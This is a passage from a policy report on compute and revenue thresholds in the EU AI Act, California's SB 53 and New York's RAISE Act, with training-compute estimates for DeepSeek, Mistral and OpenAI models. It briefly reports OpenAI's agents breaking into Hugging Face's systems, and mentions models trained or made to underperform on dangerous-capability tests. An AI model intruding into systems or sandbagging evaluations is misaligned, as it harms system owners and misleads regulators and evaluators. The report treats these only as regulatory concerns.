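| Training data | No condition for the exemption; a public summary is a separate duty | Complete description, detailed enough to build an equivalent system |
| Information on capabilities and limitations | Required | Not a separate requirement |
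| Earning money from the model | Can forfeit the exemption | No separate condition |
| Systemic risk | Ends the exemption | Irrelevant |

Mixtral's permissive licence, Apache 2.0, meets the Commission's conditions, so the model qualifies for the EU's exemption if the published information is complete enough, even though it failed the OSI's review. Developers who want to keep their data secret can get the exemption much more easily than the OSI's label.

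Llama's licence fails both. Its limit of 700 million monthly active users is almost exactly the Commission's example of an unacceptable threshold, although the guidelines do not name Meta. Meta might be able to defend some of its bans on particular uses as safety restrictions, but Llama would still not qualify for the exemption while the user limit remained. Meta's refusal to license its newer multimodal models in the EU is also hard to reconcile with a right of access for everyone.

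Meta therefore has to document even the small Llama models and appoint a representative in the EU. Like other providers, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Meta could regain the exemption for future small models by choosing a different licence.

BLOOM, by contrast, failed the OSI's test because of its restrictions on use, but the Commission might accept those restrictions if each is proportionate to a real risk.

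### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not punish providers for ignoring their duties. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, restrict or recall them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

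The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected providers to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose models and systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so it has seen the process first-hand but also has a commercial interest in companies taking it seriously.

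The Commission's tone hardened after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents, and the signatories of the open letter urged it to follow up with evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary.

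The procedural rules for fines were still in draft in October. Under the draft, any of six investigative steps would restart the Commission's five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A provider that wrongly decided in 2026 that its model was outside a category could therefore be fined well into the 2030s.

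Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. Meta refused to sign it, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. Meta is still subject to the Act, and the guidelines warn that companies outside the code will have to explain their own methods and may receive more requests for information. Signing does not give a company a legal presumption of compliance, which only harmonised standards can provide. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

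### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It did not change the 10^25 threshold or delay the duties for general-purpose models, but it delayed many of the rules for high-risk systems. A recruitment firm that sells software for ranking job applicants now has until December 2027 to meet those rules, while the developer of the underlying model has had duties since August 2025.

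The Omnibus also widened the AI Office's role. Previously, the Office supervised an AI system built on a general-purpose model only if the same provider had developed both. With some exceptions, it now also supervises systems whose provider belongs to the same group of companies as the model's provider, as the European Parliament and Council of the EU explain in the recitals. If one subsidiary trains a model and another sells a chatbot based on it, the group will usually deal with the AI Office instead of national authorities.

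The European Commission promised to review its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) whenever experience or technology made it necessary. In May 2026, the Commission's page for the guidelines still had only the original text, with the 10^23 FLOP threshold and the one-third rule.

### Classifying a trillion-parameter open model

In late October 2026, The Next Web reported that Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters. A model that large is clearly general-purpose if it generates text and performs a broad range of tasks. But its size alone does not put it in the systemic-risk class, because that classification depends on how many parameters are active for each token and how much training data Mistral used.

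Mistral's previous model in the series, Large 3, has 675 billion parameters but uses only about 41 billion per token. By the usual formula, its pre-training would have needed more than 40 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. If Large 4 used 50 billion parameters per token, it would need about 33 trillion tokens. If it used 100 billion, it would need about 17 trillion, only slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1. Synthetic data and later training would add to the total compute.

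If Large 4 is below the threshold and Mistral's licence qualifies, the open-source exemption applies. Above the threshold, the licence makes no difference.

Mistral could then try to rebut the presumption by showing that Large 4 is well behind the most advanced models. The European Commission expects that standard to rise over time, which should help companies some distance behind the leaders. It also considers how far a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe. The provider must meet its duties while the Commission considers the case.

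### Who gained

Small developers gained most from the Commission's choices. Raising the threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 freed many academic and experimental models from the rules, and the one-third rule protects almost everyone who fine-tunes a model. A start-up that trains a small model on a very large amount of data can still be covered, but releasing the model under an open licence removes much of the paperwork.

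European companies benefit mainly as users of other companies' models. A German manufacturer can adapt an American or Chinese open model without becoming its provider, and the original developer remains responsible for documenting it unless the exemption applies. Mistral benefits from the lenient treatment of permissive licences and optional paid services. It has less to gain from the Commission's promise to give "particular consideration" to companies that had not released a model with systemic risk before August 2025. If Epoch AI's estimate for Mistral Large 2 is right, Mistral had already released such a model in 2024.

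The results for large American companies are mixed. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train models so far above both thresholds that the change to 10^23 did not affect their main products. They gained a year without fines, two years to make older models comply, and the right to exclude a parent model's training compute when they distil a smaller model from it. Meta lost the open-source exemption under its existing licence, but Microsoft can qualify for it with its Phi models, which it released under the MIT licence.

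The Commission's published reasons do not show that any of these companies got the wording it wanted. The Commission said it set the higher threshold because of the research models in its examples, and based the one-third rule on how much training it expected would change a model significantly.

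## Why training compute became a weaker guide to capability, 2024 to 2026

Legislators in the EU and the United States chose compute thresholds because they assumed, with good evidence, that models trained with more compute are more capable. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) shows data on 231 language models in which more compute generally meant fewer errors in predicting the next token. But the study, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also warns that the link has weakened.

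DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is the best-known early example. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B five months earlier. DeepSeek nevertheless reported that V3 beat Llama on most benchmarks and came close to the best closed models. Better algorithms, distillation, reinforcement learning and extra computation when answering all help developers get more capability from less training compute, and the laws treat each differently.

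### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding architectures, training methods and ways of selecting data that achieve the same results with fewer operations. Estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a range for the efficiency gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times per year.

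The difference greatly affects which models a fixed threshold covers. At the slower rate, a developer matching Llama 3.1 405B two years later would need about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the EU's threshold. At the faster rate, it would need about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the threshold.

Neither the EU nor California automatically adjusts its compute threshold as algorithms improve, and the European Commission has not yet used its power to change the EU's.

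### Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation can pass on much of a large model's ability to a small one at a fraction of the cost. *Scale or Reason?* (2025), which tested this on models of up to 14 billion parameters, notes that distillation at these sizes typically works better than reinforcement learning and costs substantially less. Someone must still pay to train the large model, so distillation mostly spreads existing abilities to cheaper models.

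The Commission does not count the compute used to train the large model towards the small model's total. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, originally covered distilled models explicitly. Maldonado notes that legislators removed that provision in March 2026 and adopted California's wording.

If a large model is above the threshold, its developer already has duties for it. This is a reasonable argument for leaving the large model's compute out of the total for a small model distilled from it. But those duties do not extend to the small model if another company distils it, and if the small model is open-weight, people can use it without any of the safeguards on the original.

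### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model tasks and adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. The tasks are often ones whose results a program can check, such as solving maths problems or fixing faulty code. Until about September 2024, developers usually used a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on the training that followed, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New techniques then produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

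Epoch AI estimates that new post-training techniques let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training. The estimate comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

Judging by OpenAI's models, the effect is large. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was very large, but in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5, released that August, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, though it very likely used less training compute.

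Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained with about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If this is right, OpenAI's best model in August 2025 was below the 10^26 FLOP threshold that California adopted the next month. But the estimate may be too low, because Epoch AI also expects GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less to train than xAI's Grok 4, at around $500 million.

The EU and California both count reinforcement learning toward a model's total compute. But they count a reinforcement learning operation the same as a pre-training operation, even when the former adds much more capability.

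This advantage may not last. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, already used about 20% of its compute after pre-training, according to Erben and colleagues. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, further gains require more total compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6, which OpenAI released in 2026, to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### Extra computation when answering

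A model can also do better without further training if it writes out more intermediate steps, or answers the same question many times and picks the best answer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, Flash and Pro. Flash used about a quarter of Pro's pre-training compute, but with a larger "thinking budget" its results on reasoning tasks are comparable to Pro's. It still has less factual knowledge and does worse on the hardest agentic tasks.

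No compute threshold covers the compute a model uses to answer queries. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the AI Act, Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them attaches a duty to this compute. The Commission counts the compute used to generate text for training data towards the AI Act's threshold, but not the compute used to generate text for customers.

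The compute a model uses to answer questions would be difficult to add to the training total. The amount varies from one question to the next, and customers can often choose it, so a developer has no single figure to report before release. The Commission can still account for the effect by testing a model with a large amount of compute and designating it based on the results.

### DeepSeek's models in 2026

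Most leading developers no longer publish enough information for outsiders to calculate how much compute they used to train their models. DeepSeek does, so its recent models are useful for testing the thresholds.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
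| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

Pre-training alone put V4-Pro only 3% below the EU's threshold. If DeepSeek again used a fifth of its compute after pre-training, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model would be presumed to pose systemic risk. However, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one. It is unclear whether the Commission's exclusion for the "parent" model in distillation would let DeepSeek leave out the specialists' training, which could determine whether V4-Pro crosses the threshold.

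DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, is a clearer case. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that before post-training the model was comparable to V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with less than half the compute. The finished model matches closed frontier models on most benchmarks but falls behind on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. That gap matters because one of the main dangers frontier laws are meant to address is a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

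V4.1-Flash would have reached 10^25 FLOP only if DeepSeek had used another 5.7 × 10^24 after pre-training, which is more than it used for pre-training. The model is therefore probably a general-purpose model without systemic risk under the AI Act, unless the Commission designates it as one with systemic risk. It is also far below the threshold of 10^26 operations in American state laws.

### How many models exceed the thresholds

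Epoch AI has identified 33 models that it believes were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it can't confidently place below that figure. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the true number is now higher. The 33 models came from 12 developers. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice was drafted on the assumption that about 5 to 15 providers would have duties for models with systemic risk, so 12 was still within the expected range.

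When it can, Epoch AI calculates training compute from a model's parameters and data, or from the chips used and the length of training. For many closed models, it has to estimate compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. The estimate would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision.

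In May 2025 it also projected how many models would exceed 10^26 FLOP. It first estimated each year's largest training run from spending on chips, computing power per dollar and training time. It then assumed that other models' training compute would be distributed below that maximum much as it had been since 2010, with some adjustment for how many developers stay near the frontier.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
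|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

These figures cover only notable models that developers announce, and they count several versions built on one training run as a single model. A regulator that counted every version would get a higher number. But Epoch AI observed four months later that the compute of the best models had grown more slowly than expected, so the figure for 2027 may be too high. Maldonado still relied on the projection in August 2026.

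Another forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), puts the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP at between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. It also uses Epoch AI's data, so it is only partly independent.

### Whether to raise or lower a threshold

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. A model trained with that much compute is above the EU's threshold, while the far more capable DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is probably below it. The threshold therefore includes some weaker models and leaves out stronger ones, and no other number would solve the problem. To include V4.1-Flash on its pre-training compute, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would also bring in Llama 3 70B, a much weaker 2024 model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

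Erben and colleagues explain that whether to raise or lower a compute threshold depends on the purpose of the law. Regulators who want to examine the first models to reach a new level of ability should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. Those who want to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability should lower it as algorithms improve, though society may later learn to defend itself against that ability, which would be a reason to raise the threshold again.

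One proposal is to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and review it twice a year. The reasoning is that the current threshold covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Stan counted 36 staff in the Commission's evaluation unit, which supports the case for concentrating on fewer models.

A threshold of 10^26 would leave many more models below it. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a figure, only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26, and the estimate for Opus 4 is speculative. GPT-5 might also have been left out. The Commission could designate such models individually, but it would then have to gather the evidence itself.

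France and Germany also want a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Mistral would obviously benefit, because Epoch AI estimates that its Large 2 model was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Outside industry, Yoshua Bengio, who had backed California's SB 1047, also favours revising the threshold and letting developers contest their classification.

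The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to exceed 10^25 within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

### The case for keeping compute

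The strongest practical argument for compute is that it can give regulators early notice. According to Erben and colleagues, developers normally know one to three weeks before the main training run begins that a model will exceed a threshold. Erben and colleagues want developers to notify regulators once they have allocated the chips, again when training is complete, and again when the model is final. A regulator would then have months to prepare its tests.

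Compute is also fairly hard to hide. A regulator that asks for both the hardware-based and the parameter-based figure can see whether they agree. Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, so their records provide another check. If a model performs unusually well for its reported compute, the regulator can investigate.

Erben and colleagues doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new legal powers or international agreements. Developers can also make these checks less effective by dividing training between sites. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that this is easier for reinforcement learning because the machines exchange fewer updates.

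Defenders add that developers have tended to use the efficiency gains from better algorithms to train larger models instead of reducing their budgets. If so, the most capable models would still be among those trained with the most compute, even if the compute needed for any given ability falls.

The AI researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Most defenders of thresholds accept much of this criticism. Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as a first filter, and Ansari considers it useful for that purpose but insufficient on its own.

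A compute threshold is a good way to decide which models a regulator should test first, but a much weaker reason to ignore every model below it, as SB 53 does in defining frontier developers. The EU's threshold is easier to defend if the Commission uses its power to designate smaller models.

### Capability tests

Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Developers of equally capable models would then have the same duties, whatever methods they used.

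The main difficulty with such a definition is that it could require precautions during training, such as protecting the weights from theft, only if regulators relied on a forecast of the model's abilities.

Testing is also expensive. Benchmarks are cheap to run, but thorough red-teaming takes experts a long time, and for biological weapons it may require sensitive information. If every developer had to test its model to find out whether the law applied, universities and small companies would bear costs that they avoid under a compute threshold.

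*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that a company could train a model to score badly on known tests of dangerous abilities. Secret tests reduce this risk, but outsiders cannot check the results of a classified test, such as the cyber capabilities benchmark the federal government chose in June 2026. Evaluators can also rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, even though they can show that it has one.

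### Relative thresholds

A regulator could instead define the frontier by comparison with other models. Erben and colleagues suggest a threshold of one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. In mid-2025 that run was Grok 3's, which Epoch AI estimated at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25. Only six of the 25 models with compute estimates would have exceeded it, and Llama 3.1 405B would not have been among them.

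This approach keeps the regulator's workload fairly stable. In Epoch AI's median scenario, developers release about 11 notable models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030, compared with a total of 235 above 10^26 by then. The first figure ranges from 3 in the conservative scenario to 56 in the aggressive one.

Developers would be less certain of their duties, because a competitor's training run could change them. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and another then announces a run of 10^27. The threshold rises to 10^26, and the first company's model falls out of the category without becoming any safer. A large company could free smaller rivals from regulation by training one enormous model. If developers kept their largest runs secret, the threshold would be too low.

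A rule covering the ten most capable models would avoid some of these problems, but regulators would need to test and rank models continually, and a company could take several of the ten places with versions of one model. Neither approach covers an efficient model that is dangerous but ranks outside the top ten.

Another proposal is "effective compute", which would adjust the threshold for better algorithms as economists adjust prices for inflation. A developer would report how much compute its model would have required with the methods of, say, 2023. This would address the main weakness of a fixed threshold, but researchers haven't agreed on how to calculate effective compute, and the result depends on which measure of performance they choose.

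### Combined criteria

A compute threshold can identify some models before training, when they can't yet be tested, and capability tests can later identify efficient models that fall below the threshold. The EU already combines the two through its rebuttable presumption and the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold.

A rule that combined a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a high test score would be easier to avoid if a model had to meet both conditions, because a developer could reduce either one. If meeting one condition were enough, the developer would have to stay below both thresholds, but the rule would also cover more harmless models.

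Regulators could decide with little effort which smaller models to test by checking published benchmark scores and examining only the models that perform unusually well for their compute. A model such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would stand out immediately. Developers could still withhold scores or make their models deliberately underperform, but a company trying to sell its model would lose business by doing so.

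Another criterion is the number of people who use a model. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure this, because some risks, such as bias, grow as a model becomes more widely used. A company can easily count the customers of its own service, but nobody can reliably count the people who run an open-weight model on their own computers. In either case, the count is available only after release. American states have instead added tests of company size, which are easy to apply but measure little about the model.

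*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also suggests a safety margin. Later improvements, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute, so regulators could require some precautions well below the main threshold. But this would put some of the burden back on the smaller developers that a high threshold is meant to spare.

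### Whether developers have avoided the thresholds

Developers can stay below a threshold. Ansari, citing work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four methods: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding an existing model, and using extra compute when the model answers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that companies might find "creative ways" to account for their compute. These descriptions are not evidence that any particular company has used any of these methods.

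Low training compute doesn't show that a developer intended to avoid regulation, because each of these methods also saves money. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's smaller training budget to competition and the high returns from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says it chose efficient designs because of the cost of running its models.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training used 97% of the EU's compute threshold, but this is weak evidence that DeepSeek was trying to stay below it. A company with that aim would have been unwise to leave so little room for post-training, which the EU also counts. DeepSeek also published the figures that let outsiders calculate the total.

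Economists sometimes detect avoidance by checking whether unusually many companies are just below a legal limit. Epoch AI's data is not yet precise enough for this test, because its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, far more than the gap between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25. The Commission could investigate more directly by asking for a developer's training plans. Plans showing that the developer shortened a training run specifically to stay below 10^25 would be much better evidence than the final compute total.

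## How American states added company size to the definition, 2025 to 2026

A large developer can keep a model's training compute low more easily than it can hide its own size. In 2025 California's legislators added company size to their definition, so the main duties of SB 53 apply only to developers above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. New York adopted the same two tests in March 2026, and Illinois passed a related law, SB 315.

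### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the leading argument for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They share the technical doubts about compute thresholds, but they also argue that regulating one model at a time would miss dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might guard a powerful new algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also own two models that could be more dangerous together than either is alone, such as one that acts skilfully on its own but knows nothing about dangerous biology, and a much weaker one that has this knowledge.

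Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks because the safety of a widely used AI system depends on how its developer keeps monitoring it. A bank's products can likewise become risky suddenly if the bank's procedures fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Regulators can approve drugs one by one because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

Regulating the company also avoids having to define a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models, so a law that requires a report for each new one must specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities they have found in the models they are training, storing or offering to customers.

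Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, and expect this group to change more slowly than the models do, so legislators would rarely have to update the threshold. A company might try to split its spending between subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and the split would be easy to spot among so few firms.

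### The small developer with a dangerous model

The main objection is that a small or newly funded developer can also build something dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating large companies may not be enough. They think it would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would carry risks of their own, but they admit they don't have a very good answer for the other developers.

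After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom commissioned a working group of experts. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), called generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable" in current conditions. It said such thresholds can miss small developers with influential models, such as DeepSeek, and can cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

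SB 53 avoids the second problem by combining revenue with compute. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales has no duties under the law unless it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The first problem remains, but DeepSeek is a poor example of it because pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro used only about a tenth of California's compute threshold. The law would therefore exclude DeepSeek even without a revenue test.

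Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, is a better example. It had reportedly raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without releasing a product. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs a little over $110 million, so the company could afford many such runs while earning almost no revenue. A test based on research spending, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, could subject such a company to the full requirements, but California's revenue test puts it in the lighter tier.

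### How SB 53 changed in the legislature

Two analyses by the Assembly's privacy committee show how the definition changed in the summer of 2025.

| | Text of 8 July | Committee amendments of 16 July | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | One model above 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
| Revenue test | None | Above $100 million | Above $500 million, for the heavier duties |
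| Developer that passes only the compute test | Full duties | No duties | Light duties |
| Models the duties concern | All of the developer's foundation models | The same | Only those above 10^26 operations |
| Who can change the definition | The Attorney General, from 2027 | The same | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

In its July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the first revenue test was meant to protect start-ups. It also cited the working group's view that compute is an imperfect basis for deciding what a law covers, although the group had advised against tests of company size too. The committee took the $100 million figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic published on 7 July.

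This is unusually direct evidence of a company's influence on a definition, because the legislators named their source. But Anthropic's revenue was already far above the threshold, so the number did not exempt it. It stood to gain a rule that also bound its main competitors. In its letter of support, reprinted in the committee's September analysis, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and would create a level playing field. Anthropic would therefore have had to change relatively little.

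By September lawmakers had raised the figure to $500 million. The committee lists this among several changes "to address opposition concerns", but doesn't say whose. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, had complained in July that the bill's protocols would burden start-ups and smaller companies, and the higher threshold partly addresses that complaint. Its letter also criticised a $100 million compute-cost threshold, which was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53.

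The increase did not help every small developer. A company with a frontier model and revenue of $300 million moved from full duties to light ones, but a company with revenue of $50 million now had light duties, when the July amendments would have exempted it completely.

The other two changes match written objections more closely. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade associations argued that the bill covered large foundation models in general and unfairly made companies justify leaving any of them out of their safety protocols. Under that version, a company that had trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations would also have had to publish a transparency report for a new model trained with 10^24. The September text no longer covered the smaller models. This helped every large developer but moved the law away from what Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. One of their examples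 is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used too little compute to count legally as a frontier model.

The same trade associations objected to the Attorney General's power to redefine a "large developer" by regulation, writing that the office should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" to decide who is subject to the law. But the power covered only well-resourced developers at the frontier, and the Attorney General would have had to ask the legislature for permission to go further. Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, had welcomed the power as a way to keep the definition up to date. The September text replaced it with nonbinding recommendations.

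The associations did not get the change they put first in both letters, a law that would "focus on model risk, not developer size". In September they complained that the bill applied only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. That overlooked the lighter tier, but its duties are so limited that the complaint was largely fair. Large technology companies belong to these associations and would have benefited from a law that also covered their smaller rivals. The letters don't show whether this was the motive.

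### What each tier has to do

Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) describes the law as largely adopting the working group's recommendations, though the revenue test is a clear exception.

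| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new frontier model: release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to make contact | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
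| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Leave employees who report serious dangers free from retaliation | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using models inside the company | No | Yes |
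| Run an anonymous internal channel for employees' warnings | No | Yes |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, because a frontier model does one of several listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. The framework must explain how the company looks for such risks, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased model weights and whether it uses outside evaluators. The law sets no standard for these methods, so a company can choose a weak one as long as it describes it honestly and follows it.

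The lighter tier mainly lets the state learn that a smaller developer exists, since the list of what such a developer must publish contains almost nothing about danger. A laboratory with no revenue could train the most capable model in the world, publish its release date and supported languages, and meet the reporting duty without testing whether the model can help build a weapon. It would have to report a critical incident after one occurred, but according to the committee's September analysis, the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies to large frontier developers.

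The revenue test also works with a delay. If a company earned $300 million in 2025 and $2 billion in 2026, it would have only the lighter duties throughout 2026, however powerful its models became that year.

### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2025) in June 2025, before California had settled the text of its own law. The New York act was stricter and defined frontier models differently. A model qualified if it used more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or if a developer had distilled it from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. The duties applied to "large developers", those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. They could not release a model that created an unreasonable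 risk of critical harm, and faced penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

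The amended law, as printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definitions almost word for word. The amendments removed the cost minimum, the clause on distilled models and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. They lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, which again apply only to large frontier developers. The new definition of a large developer excludes some companies but brings others into scope, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes it as a narrowing. These invented cases show both effects.

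| Developer | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory without revenue that spends $150 million training a model with 1.3 × 10^26 operations | Full duties | Light duties |
| Rich company whose only frontier-scale model uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations and costs $80 million | No duties | Full duties |
| Rich company, already covered, that distils a small model for $10 million | Duties extend to the small model | No duties for the small model |
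| Start-up that distils another company's frontier model for $10 million | No duties | No duties |

The second case will become more common as computing gets cheaper, so removing the cost minimum widens the law over time.

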